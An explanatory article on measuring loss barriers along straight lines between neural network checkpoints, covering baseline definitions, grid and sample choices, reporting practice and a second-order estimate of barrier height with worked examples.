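# Loss barriers on straight lines between training checkpoints: how to measure them and what they show

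## What it means to interpolate between checkpoints

A loss barrier is the rise in a neural network's loss along the straight line between two saved copies of its weights. Researchers measure barriers to find out whether two training runs reached the same solution and whether averaging two networks will produce one that works. Both uses depend on treating a network as a point in a space.

### A network as a point

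A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x, such as an image, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. Its architecture fixes the form of the computation, including the number of layers, their widths and how each feeds the next. The weights θ are the adjustable numbers in that computation. Together, the architecture and weights determine the function completely. Written out in a fixed order, the weights form one long vector. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained a version of the small image classifier ResNet-20 with 274,000 weights and a version of VGG-16, an older design, with 14.7 million. Large language models have billions.

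The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network with weights θ performs on a set of examples. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy. The network converts its scores into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label, averaged over the examples. Spreading probability evenly over ten labels gives a loss of log 10, about 2.3, while near-certainty about the correct label gives a loss close to zero. The loss also depends on the architecture and the data. When those are fixed, as in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018), every point in weight space has a single loss, like a height on a map, which is why people use the terms "loss surface" and "loss landscape". But weight space has one dimension per weight, not a map's two, so intuitions from real hills often fail.

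Training starts with small random weights θ and adjusts them to lower the loss. The gradient, the vector of slopes with respect to each weight, points in the direction of steepest increase, so the optimizer steps the other way. Because computing the gradient over all the data at every step would be slow, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small batch of examples. It updates θ ← θ − ηg, where g is the estimate and the learning rate η scales the step. The ResNet-20 runs of Frankle and colleagues take about 63,000 such steps with 128 images per batch. The batches come in random order, and the training code often also distorts each image at random (data augmentation). This combined randomness, called SGD noise, makes two runs with the same settings and starting weights end at different points.

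A checkpoint is the full set of weights saved at one step of training. It is stored as a list of named arrays, often alongside other records that let training resume. Two checkpoints can be interpolated when their lists match. *AlphaWiSE* (Jain, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which blends checkpoints of a retrieval model with about 182 million weights, requires arrays with the same name to have the same shape and represent the same component.

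### Points on the line

For two matching checkpoints θ₁ and θ₂, the line between them is

θ_α = (1−α)θ₁ + αθ₂,

where the interpolation coefficient α runs from 0 to 1. The formula acts on each weight separately. A weight that is 0.8 in the first checkpoint and 0.4 in the second becomes 0.7 at α = 0.25. The result is another vector of the right length, so it defines a working network with the same architecture and running cost as either endpoint. One can feed it data and compute its loss. Nobody trained it, however, and nothing guarantees that it does anything useful.

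Averaging weights is different from averaging predictions. The midpoint of the line is a single network, f(x; ½θ₁ + ½θ₂). A prediction average, or ensemble, is ½f(x; θ₁) + ½f(x; θ₂), which requires running both networks. The two generally give different outputs because f is not linear in its weights, since later layers' weights multiply outputs that already depend on earlier layers' weights.

A toy model shows the difference between averaging weights and averaging predictions. In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) consider a network with two weights, y = w₁w₂x, trained to output 1 when x = 1. Any weights whose product is 1 solve the problem, including (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the sign of each weight must match the sign of the other. Averaging the predictions of these two solutions gives the correct answer, 1, but averaging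 their weights gives (0, 0), a network that outputs 0 for every input. With squared error, the loss at a fraction α of the way from one solution to the other is 16α²(1−α)², which is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle.

Interpolating between real networks can fail just as badly. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained two VGG-16 networks from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the middle of the straight line between the two networks, test error reached 90%, the same as random guessing.

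Other pairs average well. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the image-text model CLIP 72 times for ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark. The best single model scored 80.38%, compared with 79.97% for a uniform average of the weights and 81.19% for an average of the outputs. Averaging the weights produces a single model that needs only one pass per input, instead of the pass through every model needed to average outputs.

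Wortsman and colleagues also derive an approximation for the difference in loss between averaging weights and averaging predictions, valid when the network's outputs change almost linearly along the line. It favors averaging weights when the loss curves upward along the line, and has a second term that favors averaging predictions when the endpoints' scores disagree. This second term shrinks when the averaged network is confident.

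### Modes, basins and curvature

A mode is a trained solution with low loss. Two modes have mode connectivity if a continuous path of low loss, of any shape, joins them. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) define the low-loss region as all weights with loss at or below a chosen threshold, and require the path to stay inside it. Linear mode connectivity (LMC) is stricter because it requires the straight line between the modes to have a barrier near zero.

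In the two-weight network, two solutions can be connected by a curved path of zero loss even though the loss rises along the straight line between them. The solutions (2, ½) and (½, 2) both lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and every point on the curve between them has zero loss. The straight line leaves the curve, and at its midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the product w₁w₂ is 1.56 and the loss is 0.32.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) observe in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* that the literature often uses "basin" loosely for any area of relatively low loss. If curved low-loss paths join practically every pair of solutions, that usage puts them all in one basin, so the term can't distinguish between them. Their definition requires a basin to be a convex set of weights, meaning a set that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The loss must stay close to its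 average within the set and be higher just outside it.

For work on barriers, the useful definition of a basin is a linearly connected region of low loss. Calling a basin convex is a stronger claim about the loss itself, because it requires that the loss along every segment inside the region never rise above the straight line between its values at the endpoints. A region with shallow ripples across its floor could be a basin without being a convex one.

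The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is the standard tool for describing the loss surface around a single point. For a direction v, vᵀHv is the curvature of the loss along v. The surface is steep along v when this value is large and flat when it is near zero. The matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so even the 25,418-weight network that *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) analyzes this way has a Hessian with about 646 million entries.

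The Hessian's main limitation for comparing checkpoints is that it describes the loss only near a single point. At the solution (1, 1) of the two-weight network, it gives zero curvature in the direction (1, −1). But moving to (1 + t, 1 − t) produces a loss of t⁴, which is negligible at t = 0.1 and equals 1 at t = 1. Lanzillotta and Hofmann raise the same objection for real networks, where local approximations offer limited guidance about flatness at finite distances. They also caution that constant loss does not imply constant outputs, because a network can get worse on some examples and better on others while the average loss stays the same. This caution applies to interpolation too.

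### Why use a straight line

Interpolation directly measures the loss across the finite distance between two checkpoints. It also takes little compute, because one only picks values of α, builds the network at each and runs it over the data, with no training. Frankle and colleagues use 30 evenly spaced values. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses steps of 0.1 for its vision models. By contrast, finding one curved path with the method of Draxler and colleagues takes about as much compute as training the network again.

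The line also has no free parameters once its endpoints are chosen, so two laboratories with the same checkpoints will examine the same set of networks. But a curve has to be fitted, and different fits give different curves. Garipov and colleagues twice trained a path with a single bend between the same two VGG-16 networks, changing only the random seed. The two bends ended up 29.6 apart in weight space, compared with 50 for the endpoints.

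Convexity gives the line a natural reference point. If the loss were convex, then for every α

L(θ_α) ≤ (1−α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂),

so the loss could never rise above the chord between its two endpoint values. A single point above the chord is enough to show that the loss is not convex. The reverse inference fails, since a line samples one direction out of thousands or billions and a flat result leaves the rest untested. A high line doesn't settle much about separation either: a low path may still go around the obstacle.

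### How the method developed

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the technique in 2014, using lines from a network's initial weights to its trained weights. The loss fell smoothly along these lines, in a roughly convex curve, and they concluded that the tasks were relatively easy to optimize. A line between two solutions from different random seeds did cross a barrier. In 2018 Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues independently found curved paths of nearly constant loss between separately trained networks, which was evidence against the older view that solutions lie in isolated valleys. Loss was still high along the straight lines between those networks. In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter found a straight connection between small networks trained from the same initial weights on disjoint parts of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Frankle and colleagues, who cited this as the only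 earlier example they knew of, then found linear mode connectivity in standard image classifiers, provided that the two copies shared an early stretch of training.

The results from initial-to-final lines have held up less well. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the measurements on larger networks and found that the loss stays high until close to the trained end. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation*, showed that the shape of the loss curve along such a line need not reflect how hard the training problem is.

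### Four kinds of pair

The meaning of a barrier depends heavily on how the two checkpoints are related. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) sorts methods for combining networks in weight space largely by where the models came from, and barriers can be sorted in a similar way.

| Pair | Training they share | What separates them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two moments of one run | Everything up to the earlier checkpoint | Further steps of the same run |
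| Sibling runs | Everything up to a fork point | SGD noise after the fork |
| Models fine-tuned from one parent | The parent's pretraining | SGD noise, and often settings, data or task |
| Independently trained networks | None | Initial weights and all of training |

To make sibling runs, a researcher copies a network at some training step, the fork point, and trains the copies separately under different SGD noise. If the fork point is step 0, the siblings share only their random initial weights, which is not always enough to prevent a barrier. Neyshabur and colleagues found clear barriers between image classifiers trained from the same random weights.

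Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on new data. Models fine-tuned from one parent are like siblings that fork at the end of pretraining, but they need separate treatment because the data, and therefore the loss surface, usually change at the fork. If one copy learns to classify X-rays and the other sketches, each task has its own loss surface, and the experimenter has to say which loss is plotted along the line. The training settings may also differ. For example, the 72 CLIP models fine-tuned by Wortsman and colleagues vary in learning rate, training length, augmentation and other settings.

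Reordering a network's hidden neurons, along with their weights, does not change its function, so two independently trained networks may have learned much the same thing but stored it in different neurons. Interpolating directly between them then mixes weights that have unrelated roles. Researchers therefore often align the two networks first, transforming one to match the other without changing what it computes. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* aligns public vision and language models this way before measuring the barrier.

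Yao and colleagues say that linear mode connectivity commonly appears when networks share early training or have undergone alignment of this kind. A low barrier is therefore close to automatic for some pairs, though it would be surprising for others. Frankle and colleagues point out the extreme case, in which siblings forked after the last step of training are trivially stable because they are the same network.

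## How to measure a barrier

Once the kind of pair is settled, measuring the barrier between two checkpoints takes seven steps.

1. Choose the two checkpoints, and record how much training they share.
2. Fix the set of examples on which to compute the loss.
3. Choose a grid of values of α from 0 to 1, and build the network θ_α at each value.
4. Evaluate every network on the same examples, after recomputing any stored normalization statistics.
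5. Subtract a baseline from the loss at each grid point.
6. Take the largest result.
7. Repeat with pairs trained from other random seeds, and report the average and the spread.

Almost every step leaves a choice open, and researchers have made these choices differently. The baseline can change the answer most.

### Three definitions

Frankle and colleagues take the highest error on the line and subtract the average of the two endpoint errors. For loss, this mean-baseline barrier is

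B_mean = max_α L(θ_α) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)].

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) and *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) give this definition only for endpoints with roughly equal losses. This restriction is easy to overlook. For example, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* applies the mean baseline to public models that different teams may have trained to different losses.

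Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, measure from the chord instead:

B_chord = max_α { L(θ_α) − [(1−α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂)] }.

One reason to measure from the chord when the endpoint losses differ is that a loss that changes linearly from one endpoint to the other then has no barrier. When the endpoint losses are equal, the chord is flat and the two formulas agree.

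Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, use no baseline and say that a line contains a barrier if the loss rises along any stretch of it. They wrote this definition for lines from a network's initial weights to its trained weights. The direction matters because every fall in loss becomes a rise when the line is followed in reverse. The definition also ignores the size of the rise, so 0.001 counts as much as 1. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, measure that size, in effect as the largest increase in loss from any point on the line to any later point. For image classifiers trained on the CIFAR datasets, it averaged 0.016 with SGD and 0.626 with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

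### The same line, three answers

Suppose an early checkpoint has a loss of 2.0 and a later one has a loss of 1.0, with three measurements in between.

| α | Loss | Loss minus mean baseline | Loss minus chord baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0 |

The mean baseline gives a barrier of 0.5, and the chord baseline gives 0.15. By Vlaar and Frankle's definition there is no barrier, because the loss falls at every step along the line from the early checkpoint to the later one.

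The mean-baseline barrier of 0.5 gives no information about the interior of the line, because the highest loss is at the early checkpoint. This measure is always at least half the difference between the endpoint losses, so a perfectly straight descent from 2.0 to 1.0 would also score 0.5. The 0.15 does reflect the interior. The loss falls more slowly than the chord at first, so it is not convex along the line, but it never exceeds its value at the early checkpoint.

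The chord baseline can also produce a large barrier where the loss never rises. This happens on lines from initial to trained weights when the loss stays high until near the end. In an idealized case with losses of 2.3, 2.3, 2.3, 2.3 and 0.1 at the same five values of α, the mean-baseline barrier is 1.1 and the chord-baseline barrier is 1.65. A finer grid would move the chord-baseline barrier closer to 2.2, because the chord keeps falling while the loss stays at 2.3.

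The mean and chord barriers can differ by at most half the gap between the endpoint losses. For sibling runs trained to completion, that gap is usually small, so the choice hardly matters. It matters most when the checkpoints come from different stages of training, where the gap may be larger than any hump between them. The mean baseline is safe only when the endpoint losses are nearly equal. The chord is the right baseline for testing convexity, while the largest rise is better for testing whether the loss climbs along the line from an earlier checkpoint to a later one.

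### Loss or error

Frankle and colleagues measure classification error, the share of examples that a network gets wrong. Error has a ceiling, so it cannot show which of two lines is worse if the interpolated networks on both do no better than random guessing. The standard ResNet-20 in their experiments is 91.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, and guessing among ten classes is 10% accurate, so the error barrier at that level is about 82 percentage points.

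Cross-entropy loss has no upper bound. If a network assigns the correct label a probability of one in a million, the loss on that example is 13.8, so a few confident mistakes can raise the average noticeably. Loss also depends on how large the network's scores are, while error depends only on which score is highest. With two labels, if the correct one scores 4 higher than the other, the loss is 0.018. Halving both scores leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the loss to 0.127.

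Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged pairs of independently trained networks. As the networks got wider, the accuracy of the averaged network approached that of the originals, but its loss stayed well above theirs. The researchers then multiplied the averaged network's scores by a constant, estimated on 20% of the test set, and computed the loss on the other 80%. With this correction, the loss barrier also approached zero as width increased. The corrected barrier is reasonable to report when accuracy is what matters, but unlike the raw barrier, it excludes the loss caused by scores of the wrong size.

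A network can also have lower loss than another without being more accurate. Ainsworth and colleagues merged two networks trained on separate datasets into one that beat both on test loss but not on accuracy. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, likewise found that interpolated text classifiers with lower loss were not consistently more accurate. Reporting both quantities takes almost no extra compute, since the same pass over the data produces them.

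### Which examples, and how many

A barrier measured on training data describes the loss surface that the optimizer worked on, while one measured on test data shows whether the networks along the line generalize, which matters to anyone planning to average weights. Entezari and colleagues report training loss by default and give test results separately.

Training and test barriers often agree. Frankle and colleagues found that the two were nearly identical for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. For their two larger ImageNet networks, the training barrier was slightly higher throughout, enough that Inception-v3 never met their criterion for stability on training data at the fork points they tried. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) found that the difference between training and test barriers grew with the complexity of the dataset. A test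 barrier therefore can't be used in place of a training barrier on a hard task.

The number of examples limits how small a barrier one can detect. Juneja and colleagues drew 512 random examples for each pair of models. Their classifiers are about 84% accurate on one of the tasks, so an accuracy measured on 512 examples has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. For ResNet-20 on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the standard error is under 0.3 points. Juneja and colleagues used the same examples at every α, which removes part of this noise because an unusually hard sample raises the loss along the whole line. When they repeated one analysis with 256 examples, the models still fell into the same groups, but a correlation between those groups and the models' behavior weakened.

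Small samples reduced the computation, but interpolating between all pairs in a set of 100 models still took 114 GPU-hours with 512 examples and steps of 0.1.

### Grid spacing

A grid can miss a peak that falls between its points, so without noise a coarse grid understates the barrier. For a smooth hump the effect is tiny. The 30 evenly spaced values of Frankle and colleagues skip the midpoint if they include both endpoints, but the nearest value is only 0.017 away. If the hump is a parabola centered on the midpoint, the grid understates its height by about 0.1%. The 11-point grid of Altıntaş and colleagues includes the midpoint, so it would find the same peak exactly. A finer grid is worth the extra computation when the curve may have narrow features or change abruptly near one end. Lucas and colleagues used 50 steps for their lines from initial to trained weights.

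Some researchers evaluate only the midpoint. Entezari and colleagues found that this changed the barrier by less than 0.0001 in their experiments, so they used it to save computation. The mean and chord baselines are equal at α = ½, so the choice between them doesn't affect the result, but a single point doesn't show the rest of the curve. In the five-point example, the midpoint gives 0.10, which differs from both the mean-baseline and chord-baseline barriers. The shortcut suits independently trained networks of similar quality, whose curves tend to peak in the middle, but it needs checking for any other kind of pair.

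A midpoint value can also be negative. Ito and colleagues report an average loss barrier of −0.003 for wide networks trained on MNIST and then aligned, so the averaged network had slightly lower loss than its parents' mean loss. With the chord baseline, a maximum over the whole line can't be negative, because the excess is zero at both endpoints.

A measured barrier can't be negative, so random errors at interior grid points bias it upward, and a truly flat line will usually appear to have a small positive barrier. Kiss and colleagues measured a similar bias when searching for the best point on a line instead of the worst. Starting from trained ResNet-20 networks of 16 times the standard width, they moved in random directions, which should not improve accuracy. At a fixed α, test accuracy changed by an average of −0.002 percentage points. When they picked the best α on each line using the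 test set itself, the search alone produced an average gain of 0.031 points.

### Seeds and averages

Barriers can vary widely between pairs of networks, so a measurement from one pair may not be representative. Ito and colleagues merged three pairs of VGG-11 networks without alignment and measured an average accuracy barrier of 1.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Vlaar and Frankle trained a ResNet-18 without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and found barriers between initial and trained weights for some seeds but not others, so an average over such runs may not describe any of them.

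Frankle and colleagues train three runs from each of three initializations and average over the nine pairs of runs that share an initialization. These pairs are not independent, because each run appears in two of them. Entezari and colleagues trained ten networks to form five separate pairs. Each design is sensible for its purpose, but the spread across overlapping pairs tends to understate the uncertainty.

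The average barrier over several pairs also depends on whether one takes the maximum before or after averaging. Suppose one pair has a narrow peak of height 1 at α = 0.3 and another has the same peak at α = 0.7. The average of the two barriers is 1, but the peak of the averaged curve is only 0.5. Frankle and colleagues average the barriers, which is better because the averaged curve isn't the loss curve of any actual pair.

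Recording the seeds makes the comparison repeatable. Altıntaş and colleagues set separate seeds for the initial weights, the data order and the augmentation, so they can vary any one while holding the others fixed.

### What counts as zero

Frankle et al. treat a barrier below 2 percentage points of error as zero. They chose this margin to allow for noise and to match the increases in error that Draxler et al. and Garipov et al. had found along curved paths between networks. Altıntaş et al. give the same figure as an example of a low barrier.

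The two-point threshold is a convention, and how large a rise it represents relative to a network's usual error depends on the task. Frankle and colleagues' small MNIST network has an error of 1.7%, so a rise of 2 points would more than double its mistakes. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 has an error of 8.3%, so the same rise would increase its mistakes by about a quarter.

The threshold for counting an excess as a barrier can decide whether a pair counts as linearly connected. Ito and colleagues describe their midpoint barriers for wide networks without alignment as very small, but the largest, 2.7 points of accuracy for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, would fail the 2-point test. *AlphaWiSE* reports a barrier on 18 of the 21 lines between checkpoints of its retrieval model, and that count also depends on the threshold.

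Loss has no comparable convention, and a fixed cutoff would be hard to justify across tasks whose losses differ by orders of magnitude. One defensible approach is to estimate the noise in each experiment, for example by resampling the evaluation examples, and to call a barrier zero only if it falls within that noise. With enough data, though, even a trivial rise will exceed the noise, so the threshold should also reflect how large a rise would matter.

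### Comparing across tasks

An error barrier of 10 points is more severe for a classifier with 40% accuracy than for one with 95%. To compare the same architecture on different datasets, Altıntaş and colleagues divide the error barrier by the average test accuracy of the two endpoints. A 10-point barrier then becomes 0.25 at 40% accuracy and 0.105 at 95%.

Dividing the barrier by the endpoints' accuracy also removes most of the difference between tasks in how large a barrier can get. On a ten-class task with 90% accuracy, collapsing to random guessing lowers accuracy by 80 points. On a 100-class task with 40% accuracy, the same collapse lowers it by only 39 points. After division, the two barriers are 0.89 and 0.975. But a normalized barrier can grow just because the endpoints became less accurate, even if the drop in accuracy between them is unchanged, so a paper should report the unnormalized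 barrier too.

*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) measures the loss barrier as the highest loss on the line divided by the lowest, so a flat line gives a ratio of 1. The ratio makes tasks with different loss scales comparable, but it is very sensitive when the lowest loss is close to zero, as training loss often is. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 gives the same ratio as a rise from 0.1 to 1. Unequal endpoints can also push the ratio above 1 when there is no barrier. In the five-point example, the ratio is 2 although the loss only falls.

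For language models, barriers in loss are easier to compare than differences in perplexity, provided that both models split text into tokens in the same way. Perplexity, which *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* reports alongside loss, is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a given rise in loss always changes perplexity by the same proportion. The size of the difference in perplexity depends on the starting point. Adding 0.1 to the loss multiplies perplexity by about 1.105, which takes one model from 10 to 11.05 and another from 100 to 110.5.

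### What a single maximum hides

The mean-baseline and chord-baseline barriers can both be zero even when a ridge separates two low regions of the line. For example, if the losses along the line are 1.0, 0.6, 1.0, 0.6 and 1.0, the ridge is 0.4 high, but both barriers are zero because no point has a higher loss than the endpoints.

Juneja and colleagues designed the convexity gap, which detects this shape. It is the largest chord-baseline barrier on any sub-segment of the line, so it compares every pair of points and would give 0.4 here. When they grouped text classifiers by the convexity gap, the groups had a correlation of −0.65 with the models' accuracy on a diagnostic test, compared with −0.49 for groups based on the ordinary chord-baseline barrier. The convexity gap had the stronger correlation even though it was measured on a smaller sample of 256 examples. *Linear Mode Connectivity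 under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures the barrier from the average of the local minima on the line to deal with a similar problem. Some of its interpolated networks had lower loss than the endpoints, but the line still contained a hump with a matching drop in accuracy.

Even small dips can be real. Kiss and colleagues aligned 50 pairs of wide ResNet-20 networks and found that moving a tenth of the way from either network toward the other raised test accuracy by 0.18 points on average, before accuracy fell toward the middle. Plots in several earlier papers show the same feature, mostly without comment. Dips also occur between checkpoints of one run, where they can be the main reason for averaging weights.

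The maximum doesn't measure the barrier's width either. A spike between α = 0.45 and α = 0.55 can be as high as a plateau from 0.1 to 0.9, although the plateau covers eight times as much of the line. The area under the curve distinguishes the two. Juneja and colleagues measured this area after subtracting the lowest loss on the line, and found that it grouped their models less cleanly than the convexity gap did.

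The position of the loss peak affects which networks on the line are usable. Most blends remain usable if the peak is near one endpoint, but a peak in the middle rules out the equal average. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) preserves the peak's position by treating the barrier as a function of α.

### What to state with a barrier

The most useful thing to publish is the loss and the error at every grid point for every pair, because other researchers can then apply their own baseline, threshold or normalization. Even with the full curves, a barrier is comparable with another only if the paper also states:

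- which checkpoints it compares, how much training they share, and whether anyone aligned them first;
- whether the quantity is loss or error, in what units, and with what rescaling of the scores;
- the data split, the number of examples, and whether every α used the same ones;
- the grid, including whether it contains the midpoint, and how normalization statistics were handled;
- the baseline and both endpoint values, with the direction of travel if the measure depends on it;
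- the number of pairs, whether any share a run, the spread across them, and whether the maximum came before the average;
- the threshold for zero and the reason for it;
- any normalization, with the raw barrier beside it.

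## What sets the height of a barrier

Barriers range from zero to a complete collapse in performance, even between networks with the same architecture and training data. Two likely causes are how far apart the checkpoints are in weight space and how sharply the loss curves along the line between them. In *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, Singh, Adilova and colleagues combine distance and curvature in a formula that estimates the barrier from the endpoints alone.

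### A second-order estimate

The formula uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its value, slope and curvature there. Let d = θ₂ − θ₁ be the difference between the two weight vectors, and let H₁ and H₂ be the Hessians at the endpoints. Assume that both endpoints are minima, so the gradient is zero at each. The network θ_α is a step of αd away from θ₁, so expanding around θ₁ gives

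L(θ_α) ≈ L(θ₁) + ½α² dᵀH₁d.

The same network is a step of −(1−α)d away from θ₂, so expanding around θ₂ gives

L(θ_α) ≈ L(θ₂) + ½(1−α)² dᵀH₂d.

Each approximation is better near its own endpoint. Singh and colleagues therefore multiply the first by 1−α and the second by α, and add them. The endpoint losses then sum to the chord baseline, and subtracting it leaves the excess loss at α:

B(α) ≈ ½α(1−α) dᵀ[αH₁ + (1−α)H₂]d.

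The estimated barrier is the largest value of B(α). If the curvature along d is the same at both ends, the maximum is at the midpoint, where it equals ⅛dᵀHd.

Doubling the distance quadruples the estimate if the curvature stays fixed. Only curvature along d affects the estimate, because dᵀHd is the sum, over the Hessian's eigenvectors, of each eigenvalue times the squared component of d along that eigenvector. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) cites extensive work showing that trained networks have a few large eigenvalues, with most of the others near zero. Two checkpoints can therefore be far apart along flat directions and still have a low estimated barrier.

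In the worst case, dᵀHd equals the largest eigenvalue times the squared distance. *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* (2026) uses the largest eigenvalues and the distance in a theorem about the gap between the summed loss of two tasks and its chord. The paper's merging method is meant to reduce both, using sharpness-aware training to lower the eigenvalues and a shared reference point to keep the models close together.

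### Testing the formula on a double well

Singh and colleagues illustrate how barriers arise with the function L(θ) = (θ²−1)², which has minima at −1 and 1 and a hump between them. In the two-weight network, both weights equal θ along the line between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so the loss on that line is the same function.

The second derivative, 12θ² − 4, is 8 at both minima, and the distance between them is 2. The estimate at the midpoint is therefore ⅛ × 8 × 2² = 4, but the true barrier is L(0) = 1. The relative error is larger elsewhere on the line between the minima. The estimate is 16α(1−α) and the true loss is 16α²(1−α)², so their ratio is 1/[α(1−α)], which has its minimum of 4 at the midpoint.

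The formula's relative error does not shrink as the minima get closer together. For example, L(θ) = (θ²−s²)² has minima at −s and s, which are 2s apart, and the curvature at each is 8s². The estimated barrier is then 4s⁴, which is four times the true barrier of s⁴ however small s is.

### Why the estimate can fail

Second-order approximations usually improve over shorter distances because the neglected terms, which are of order ‖d‖³, shrink faster than the quadratic ones. That reasoning breaks down between two minima. Following the expansion around θ₁ all the way to θ₂ gives

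L(θ₂) = L(θ₁) + ½dᵀH₁d + R,

where R is the remainder. If the two losses are equal, then ½dᵀH₁d = −R, so the term that the formula keeps is no larger in order than the terms it drops. Unequal losses don't rescue it, since the slope along the line must also return to zero at θ₂, which again forces dᵀH₁d to be of order ‖d‖³.

This argument assumes that the Hessian changes at a bounded rate. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* makes the same assumption to bound the remainder in its own expansion. If ρ is the largest rate of change, the remainder is at most ρ‖d‖³/6.

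A loss that curves upward from one minimum must start curving downward before it can descend to another. In the double well, the curvature falls from 8 at the minima to −4 at the center. The Hessians at the endpoints don't show where this change happens, so they can't determine how high the loss gets. The formula is correct as a statement about orders of magnitude, but experiments have to show whether it gives a useful number for real networks.

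Assuming that both checkpoints are exact minima causes a separate problem, because training usually stops with some gradient left. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* explicitly allows for this in its bounds. If the endpoint gradients are g₁ and g₂, keeping them in the derivation adds α(1−α)(g₁−g₂)ᵀd to the estimate, which can reverse its sign. For example, suppose L(θ) = θ² and the checkpoints are at 0 and 1. The midpoint loss is 0.25, which is 0.25 below the chord. The formula without gradients gives 0.25 above the chord, while the version with gradients gives the correct answer. The formula without gradients is therefore a poor choice for checkpoints that are still descending.

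### How well it matches real networks

Singh and colleagues tested the formula on sibling runs of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, forked at different epochs. They judged the predictions to be in a "decent ballpark" of the measured barriers, even though they expected higher-order terms to matter at the distance between the siblings. They repeated the comparison without weight decay. They present the results as plots with no numerical measure of error, which supports a rough match in size but can't rule out errors as large as the fourfold one in the double well.

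The abstract of *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, emphasizes the role of curvature. It leaves a formal definition of the ridges between sibling runs as restricted local maxima to future work. Curvature measured at the endpoints may be a poor guide to curvature elsewhere, because *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* reports that curvature rises systematically away from the minima along low-loss paths.

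### When distance predicts the barrier

Distance takes much less computation than a Hessian, so it would be useful if distance alone predicted the barrier. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) compared distance with barrier height for pairs of networks whose training differed only by a small perturbation. They measured barriers on training loss, relative to the chord baseline.

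| Model and task | Relation between final distance and barrier |
| --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 | Strong and log-linear |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Similar to ResNet-20 |
| ViT-base, an image transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Weak or absent |
| BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on five language tasks | Weak or absent, with almost no correlation on two tasks (QNLI and CoLA) |
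| OLMo-1B, a text-generating model, fine-tuned on math problems | Clearer, closer to ResNet-20 than to BERT |

For ResNet-20, the barrier reportedly grows exponentially with the distance between checkpoints. Under the second-order formula, it would grow with the square of the distance if the curvature along the line stayed the same. One possible explanation is that pairs that end up further apart are also separated along steeper directions.

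Kwok and colleagues suggest that the relation may appear only in smaller models, but it also appears in OLMo-1B, the largest model they tested. OLMo-1B is a fine-tuned language model, as BERT is, so the weak results for BERT don't extend to all fine-tuned language models. The cause of the difference is unknown.

Checkpoints can also be far apart with almost no barrier between them. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 from late CIFAR-100 checkpoints to CIFAR-10, with small perturbations, the pairs finished 38 to 41 apart with barriers that rounded to 0.00. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the pairs finished 59 to 71 apart, and the barriers were still at most 0.01.

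Differences between two networks' weights can have little effect on the outputs when the inputs have only small components in the directions where the weights differ. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) gives an example with two 3×3 weight matrices that are about 1.24 apart, roughly three-quarters of the size of the first matrix. For the input (0.974, −0.077, 0.213), their outputs agree to within 0.001 in every coordinate. If most of the data pointed in that direction, the distance between the matrices would greatly exaggerate the difference in their outputs.

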